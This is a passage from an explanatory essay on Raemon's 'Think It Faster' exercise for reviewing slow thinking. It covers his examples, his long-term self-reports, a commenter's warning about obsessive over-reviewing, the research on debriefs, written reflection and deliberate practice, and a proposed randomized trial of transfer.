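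He worked on the design for three days. Then Habryka told him that his information hierarchy, the order of importance in which a screen presents things to the user, was disorganized. Habryka found a much better design in 20 minutes.

Raemon doesn't write out the two lists for this case, but we can reconstruct them from his account. His real list would be roughly this:

1. Start with the most obvious layout, which has a table of contents for skimming and a separate section with full definitions.
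2. Find it large and overwhelming.
3. Consider dropping the table of contents, which makes the page calmer but the terms harder to skim.
4. Keep adjusting the balance for the rest of the three days.

The magical list has one step, which is to show a plain list with one line per term and hide most of the buttons until the author starts using it. To make this believable, we have to add the thoughts that could lead to that step. The designer writes down everything the editor must do, looks for the simplest display that could do it all, and views the result as an author seeing it for the first time would. Most of step 4 in the real list then becomes unnecessary.

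Raemon also looked for moments when he could have changed course. He could have taken a break and started afresh, or stopped to think about his general strategy. He didn't count thinking about strategy as the shortest route, because it adds a step. He would still have had to get from the strategy to the design without seeing Habryka's answer. He thought the best opportunities were the times when he felt that the page was "a little hard to parse" and carried on anyway.

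He drew two lessons. The first was to find all the constraints and look for a design that meets them together, instead of trading one against another. The second was to try the simplest thing first, which isn't always the most obvious thing. Both lead to the one-line list, so we can't tell from this case which would have worked better on its own. In other cases they could lead to different designs, since the simplest design may ignore some of the constraints.

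### What the 20 minutes measured

Habryka had a draft in front of him and could see what was wrong with it, and he hadn't spent three days getting used to it. A documentary editor commented that criticizing is much easier than creating, and that even less experienced people give useful criticism because they have fresh eyes. When this editor blocks out a scene in a boring form, it never stays that way, but the boring version makes a better one easier to see.

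Three eight-hour days are 72 times as long as 20 minutes. But if somebody needed four hours to make a draft clear enough for Habryka to improve, the whole job would take four hours and 20 minutes, and three days would be only about five and a half times as long. That ratio is still large, and it's a better guide to how much time Raemon could have saved. His other example has the same weakness. Early in his career, he spent four hours on a brochure before a senior partner with ten years' experience quickly saw what to do, but the partner also had Raemon's draft to look at.

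The most practical lesson may be that Raemon should have shown Habryka the draft on the first day. Raemon lists this among his options, but one commenter thought he underrated it. Programmers learn early to try things themselves before asking a teacher, and many overcorrect and never ask for help. The commenter found that asking a colleague or ChatGPT sooner would very often have led to a faster solution.

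This seems right for the glossary editor, where 20 minutes of a colleague's time might have saved two days. But people who always ask may not learn to solve the next problem themselves. After joining the LessWrong community in 2011, Raemon got into the habit of asking cleverer people what they would do, and came to feel less able to have good ideas of his own. A person can avoid some of this by asking early and then working out what questions led to the answer, as Raemon did with Habryka's design.

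### How far to carry a lesson

Raemon describes four levels of lesson from the glossary editor, which differ in how specific the advice is and how widely he would apply it.

| Where it applies | Specific tactics | General principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface design | Avoid overwhelming people, make the hierarchy clear, and simplify or combine parts | Find all the constraints and follow a plan that can meet them |
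| Elsewhere | Use the same tactics when designing a ritual or an event centre | Do the same for any difficult problem |

He finds both sets of tactics useful, as well as the principle in its widest form. Most people he has seen generalize too little, so he suggests erring on the side of generalizing too much until that causes problems. Questioning every constraint in a routine design problem he already knows how to solve, for example, would be too much.

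Waiting for harm only works if people notice it. If a lesson wastes ten minutes on each of 20 routine tasks, people lose more than three hours in total but may never trace the loss to the lesson.

The most general lesson, to find the constraints, is also an old one, much like the first of Pólya's four phases. Raemon surely knew in some sense that a designer should do this, but he had trouble remembering it while moving boxes around a screen.

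### Thinking it faster the first time

Raemon calls the review the easy part. The harder part is noticing that you are about to think too slowly and doing something else instead, and he says he doesn't yet have a crisp exercise for that. While writing instructions for a language model, he once spent days on an elaborate set of examples, then found that the simplest prompt, with a single example, did better. He wrote down the lesson to try the simple thing first. The next day, he and his colleagues tried something elaborate on another problem before realizing that a simple approach would work.

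He therefore has people look ahead as soon as they finish the review. They ask themselves what they expect to take a long time in the next few days, what confuses them, and what they intend to solve by tinkering without much of a plan. They then choose one to three tasks from the coming week where the lesson could help, and write three short plans for remembering it. A plan works best if it specifies when to act. The glossary editor's plan could be "When a page feels a little hard to read, I'll stop and list the constraints."

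They then predict whether the plan will work, and keep improving it until they would be surprised if it failed. This gives them a small feedback loop, since they will know by the end of the week whether they remembered.

The full exercise can take an hour, which is too long for something people need to repeat often. Raemon recommends doing it thoroughly the first couple of times, then making a five-minute version. To make one, people look back over everything they wrote, pick out the most important thoughts, and ask which prompts would have led straight to those thoughts. They use only those prompts the next time something takes too long, which Raemon expects to happen at least one to three times a week. If a lesson saves ten minutes each time it comes up, it has to come up six times to make up the time spent on an hour-long review, but only once to make up the time spent on a five-minute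 one.

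## What long use and experiments show (2024–2026)

In the comments on mesaoptimizer's repost, Mo Putera asked how anyone could disprove the claim that people can train themselves to think radically faster. Putera wanted to believe the claim and saw that as a warning sign. Putera also wanted a quicker test than Yudkowsky's own suggestion, which was to try the habit for 30 years. DPiepgrass, the only person to answer, suggested trying the habit and watching for wrong conclusions, despite worrying that shortcuts hide mistakes.

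A small experiment should be enough to detect a radical speed-up. Suppose a dozen people solve puzzles for a weekend. After each puzzle, half of them spend ten minutes asking how they could have solved it faster, while the others spend that time on another puzzle. Everyone then gets the same new puzzles, and someone records their times and errors. If the reviews halved people's times, the difference would probably show, but a 10% saving would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between people. A weekend is also too short to reveal much about a habit that takes months to help, and in 2024 Raemon was still unsure how long this one takes.

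Nobody in the discussion reported running such a test. The most detailed evidence from long use comes from Raemon, who has reviewed his own practice several times.

### Two years of Think It Faster

Around January 2026, Raemon reviewed about two years of using *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*, including the time before he published it. He found it most obviously useful when it gave him a concrete new habit that he kept. One such habit is to notice the blurry feeling of not quite knowing what to do, then stop and plan how to find out. Many others are narrower habits for debugging code.

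Raemon originally put the five-minute version at the end of his instructions, almost as an afterthought. He now uses it about three times a week and gets most of the value from it. He still thinks people should do the hour-long version first, to learn what is possible, but he has never tried teaching the short one on its own and admits the long one may be unnecessary.

The exercise produces interesting results on the day of a workshop, but Raemon suspects that it helps less in the long run, because participants go home without a good way to keep up new habits. He has hired a "thinking assistant", who reminds him of his own new habits. He says the assistant also makes him more productive just by holding him accountable for working, so it is hard to tell how much of his progress comes from the exercise. Someone who does the exercise without an assistant may get less from it.

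When a reader asked for real-world results in early 2025, Raemon described three checks: whether he finds lessons that ought to save time on things he does regularly, whether he notices when they apply, and whether he seems to save time when he applies them. He conceded that the last check isn't ironclad. He found it hard to say how much faster he had become at debugging, because he used to ask a colleague when he got stuck and now more often solves the problem himself. This saves his colleagues time, but timing only Raemon's work would leave out that benefit and might even show him getting slower.

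Some research tasks would be easier to measure. In *How could I have learned that faster*, someone who has read about biological learning rules for four years complains of still finding old papers containing all their usual search keywords. They could use ten papers they found too late to work out a better way of searching, then count how many of another ten, also found late, it finds. Testing on separate papers guards against overfitting, since almost anyone can devise a search that finds papers they already have in mind.

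### Faster or more accurate?

After his first year of practice, Raemon listed the skills that had proved most general in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*:

- taking breaks or naps
- using paper, spreadsheets and large screens for problems too complicated to hold in his head
- patience
- recognizing what it feels like to understand something clearly
- working backwards from the goal
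- asking what the goal is
- keeping at least three plans or hypotheses in mind

Raemon gives no measurements, and several of these skills would make a person slower at first. On the physics puzzles, he used to look up the answer once he felt fairly sure and had run out of ideas, and he was wrong more often than right. Later he learned to wait until his model of the problem was so clear that any other answer would surprise him. He still made mistakes, mostly out of impatience, but he could tell when part of his model was vague. This skill mainly improves accuracy, and using it takes longer.

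Working backwards is more likely to save time. Raemon learned its value from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. He had been tinkering with whatever was nearby, much of which was irrelevant to the solution. He wasted fewer moves when he first asked what the last steps would have to be.

The practice itself also took a lot of time. Raemon spent two weeks on the physics puzzles, working about five hours a day.

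### Seven years of watching thoughts

Raemon has used SquirrelInHell's technique of watching how one thought leads to the next longer than he has used the Think It Faster exercise. After seven years, he was confident that it had taught him specific lessons. For example, he once spent half an hour planning an elaborate series of tests, and the first one failed in a trivial way. He concluded that he should run quick tests before planning the rest.

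He also taught the technique to three groups of about 20 people, and typically a quarter of each group said it had shown them an obvious way to improve their thinking. In roughly three other sessions, with smaller groups, most participants didn't seem to get it, so he wrote a gentler introduction. The participants judged the technique themselves on the day, and some people might report a useful insight after any hour spent thinking about how they think.

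SquirrelInHell also promised that good ideas would start to come more easily, and Raemon believes this happened to him. Fourteen years earlier, five minutes of hard strategic thinking gave him a headache, but recently he got one only after a week and a half of doing it almost constantly. He asked a few people whether he seemed smarter than a couple of years before. They said perhaps a bit, but not obviously, and they might not have noticed. Another colleague had told him some years earlier, without being asked, that he seemed smarter than before.

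The main difficulty with this evidence, as Raemon himself points out, is that some of his improvement may come from his job. He thinks most of his colleagues at Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, have also become better at getting past obstacles over the past few years, and most of them don't do these exercises. By 2026 he still felt that he had more ideas than before he started the exercises, but he had little new evidence for it.

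### When reviewing gets out of hand

One commenter on the Think It Faster exercise had independently developed a similar habit and blamed it for their severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder took a year and a half to two years to reduce. The commenter spent hours every day stuck in loops of thought, trying to turn everything they learned into simple rules and mnemonics. They found it especially paralysing to feel that they should be able to think the right thought the first time. They recognized the habit as the problem only after months of therapy.

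We can't tell from one person's account how often such harm occurs or whether the habit caused it. Someone already prone to obsessive thinking may be more likely to start reviewing their thoughts habitually and to take it too far. The commenter accepted that the exercise probably helps some people. They had found it helpful to stop early when searching for improvements, without having to prove a solution to themselves or write down every finding.

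The exercise is easy to overdo, because nearly every piece of thinking could have gone faster in some way. Raemon thanked the commenter for the warning and described his own limits. During working hours, any time he spends thinking about how he thinks has to prove worthwhile within a week. He is less strict on evenings and weekends, when he treats it partly as a hobby. Overall, he aims to spend about 10% of his time on it, or four hours in a 40-hour week.

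Raemon also warns that watching one's thoughts overwhelms some people and can disrupt a way of coping that depends on not noticing certain things. He advises people to stop if something feels off.

### Debriefs and written reflection

Others have studied a more common kind of review, the debrief (or after-action review), in which people go over what happened in a task and set goals for the next attempt. The US Army has used debriefs for decades, and they have spread to medicine and aviation.

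*Do team and individual debriefs enhance performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% over control groups, and the effect was similar for teams and individuals. Average performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with debriefs than without (d = 0.67). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with a debrief would do better than about 75% of people without one, instead of 50%. The 25% refers to this difference, so it doesn't mean that tasks took 25% less time.

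Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. But in both, a structured review usually helped people do better, which is good evidence for the general idea of reviewing one's work.

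This evidence is weaker for a researcher who reviews a chain of thought alone. *Debriefs*, an article on how teams learn, describes debriefs as meetings in which people discuss events they have just been through together. Colleagues can correct each other's memories, and an instructor may point out a mistake nobody else noticed. Even when only one person is being debriefed, someone else may lead the discussion. Pilots and soldiers also train for tasks they will soon repeat, but a mathematician who has finished a proof may never face a similar problem again.

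Giada Di Stefano, Francesca Gino, Gary Pisano and Bradley Staats came closer to studying solitary review in *Learning by Thinking* (2014). In an online experiment, people had a limited time to find numbers in a grid that added up to ten. Some then wrote about the strategies they had used before doing a second round. They did about 18% better in that round than people who hadn't reflected. Because of the time limit, their scores partly reflect speed.

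The same researchers ran a field experiment with new employees at Wipro, an Indian technology company. For part of their training, one group spent the last 15 minutes of each workday writing down the main lessons they had learned, while the control group kept working. The group that wrote scored about 23% higher on the final test, despite spending less time on the training itself. This design is especially useful because it compares reflection with the most obvious other use of the time.

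Even so, the second round used the same kind of puzzle as the first, and the final test covered the material the employees had just been learning. There is also reason for caution about the paper, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. An independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual.

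### Looking back in the classroom

Decades of mathematics teaching have produced surprisingly little evidence that Pólya's advice works well in schools. Ambrus and Barczi-Veres (2022), in *Realizing the problem-solving phases of Pólya in classroom practice*, quote researchers in Singapore who found few reports of pupils successfully looking back in any way beyond checking the answer. *Impacts of after-action reviews on mathematical learning performance* likewise describes students as often moving straight on to the next exercise, and treats how best to get them to review their work as an open question.

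Ambrus and Barczi-Veres studied one lesson with 16 boys aged 15 and 16, in a Hungarian class with extra mathematics. The boys worked in four groups to find the sum of a polygon's angles and the number of its diagonals. Each group then explained its method to the class.

The diagonals show what such a comparison can teach. One group went from corner to corner, counting fewer new diagonals as it went, and couldn't find a general formula. Others noticed that each of the n corners has n − 3 diagonals, and that adding these up counts every diagonal twice, so the total is n(n − 3)/2. For a hexagon, that gives 6 × 3/2 = 9. One boy pointed out that the same halving appears when counting handshakes in a group of people, which is a good answer to Pólya's question about using a method elsewhere.

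The lesson had no control group, and nobody tested whether the boys became better at solving problems. It also took longer than ordinary teaching, partly because the boys had trouble explaining their ideas. The class had to go over the formulas again in the next lesson and still needed practice using them.

### Practice and transfer

Raemon wants puzzles to make people better at research, so his programme depends on transfer, which means applying a skill learned on one kind of task to another kind. In February 2025, he wrote a defence of deliberate practice for sceptics of his work. He admitted that there was no robust scientific evidence that deliberate practice improves thinking about open-ended questions. He argued that focused practice with good feedback still seems more likely to help than years of work in which people seldom find out when they are wrong.

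One commenter replied that very little evidence exists for skills that improve thinking in general, and that supposed examples often apply only to one field. Raemon had asked someone to review the research on transfer. The reviewer found that a few things worked, but found few good experiments on the methods Raemon had expected to work.

He compares his skills to arithmetic. Learning arithmetic doesn't make people better at everything, but they can use it wherever it is relevant, if they notice where that is. People could likewise learn to consider more than one hypothesis and apply this in many fields. The comparison makes his claim more modest and more plausible, and it explains why noticing when a lesson applies is the hard part of his exercise.

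In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of deliberate practice to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance was associated with differences in how much they had practised.

| Field | Share of the variation in performance |
| --- | --- |
| Games | About a quarter |
| Music and sports | About a fifth |
| Education | About 4–5% |
| Professions | About 1% or less |

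Research is closer to the professions than to chess, so these figures are discouraging for Raemon. Practice also mattered more in predictable activities, like running, than in unpredictable ones, like handling an aircraft emergency, which fits aysja's worry about early-stage science. But only a few of the studies covered professions, where both practice and performance are hard to measure. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who developed the idea of deliberate practice, objected that the analysis included activities that didn't meet his definition. And because the studies mostly compared people who had practised different amounts, they don't show how much one person would gain by starting now.

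Some readers thought the practice should happen on real work from the start. One compared puzzles to lifting weights and preferred to stay strong by doing things that require strength. Another could think of only two people who had become impressive through deliberate practice, and estimated that it took a year or two of full-time effort, including difficult technical study. Raemon suggests practicing skills people need for their main projects for about 15 minutes a day, plus at least one concentrated push of 20 to 40 hours.

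None of the experiments described here tests whether reviewing a slow piece of thinking makes researchers faster at a different kind of problem.

| Evidence | What it measured | Transfer to a different kind of task | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debriefs (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli; Keiser and Arthur) | Performance in general, without separating speed from accuracy | Not the main question | Not studied as a group |
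| Puzzles with written reflection (Di Stefano and colleagues) | Correct answers under time pressure | No | No |
| Training with written reflection (Di Stefano and colleagues) | Score on a final test | No | No |
| Deliberate practice (Macnamara and colleagues) | Skill at the activity people had practised | No | Not studied as a group |
| Looking back in class (Ambrus and Barczi-Veres) | No scores, only observations of one lesson | One boy's remark about handshakes | No |

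### The trial Raemon proposed

In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raemon sketched an experiment that could fill much of this gap. A large group would spend a few months on difficult problems from several very different fields. Each problem would have a clear answer and take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. After each one, participants would review their thinking and try to draw general lessons. Participants would get the problems in a random order, and a control group would skip the programme.

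The random order would let Raemon compare people who met a given problem late in the programme with others who met the same problem early. Comparing people's results on their first and last problems would be less reliable, because the last one might simply have been easier. Suppose half the participants begin with physics and half with programming. If those who reach the programming problems second do better on them than those who started there, that would be evidence of transfer, meaning that physics had taught them something general.

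Participants would also repeatedly predict whether their current approach would work. This could show whether they were learning to search more efficiently, for example by giving up a hopeless approach after one hour instead of three. That would be an improvement only if they weren't also giving up on approaches that would have worked.

The plan would need one more group to answer Yudkowsky's question. People might do better on later problems because they had practised for months, with or without review, and a control group that skips everything can't rule this out. The extra group should work on the same problems and spend the review time on additional ones, much as the control group at Wipro kept working. The organizers should also record times, errors and who drops out. If the weakest participants leave halfway through, average performance on later problems will rise even if nobody has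 learned anything.

A trial that simply compared two groups would need about 36 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, an effect as large as the one Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found for debriefs. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which might still be worth having over a career, would take nearly 400 people in each group. Giving each person several problems would reduce these numbers, but the trial would still take months of many capable people's time.

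Raemon hadn't run the trial when he reviewed the plan after another year of workshops. He still thought it was the right thing to aim for, though he noticed that some people criticized him for not running a randomized trial while others said a proper one would cost too much. He had become more interested in helping people tell whether the practice was improving their own work, since a trial would only give them the average effect on people of some type. One reader planned to collect data on exercises based on Raemon's work during a research fellowship.

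People care most about their own results, but they can't easily measure them because they rarely do the same task twice, they get better at their job anyway, and after an hour of looking for wasted time they hope to have saved some. The average result from a good trial would at least help them judge whether to expect much before they start.
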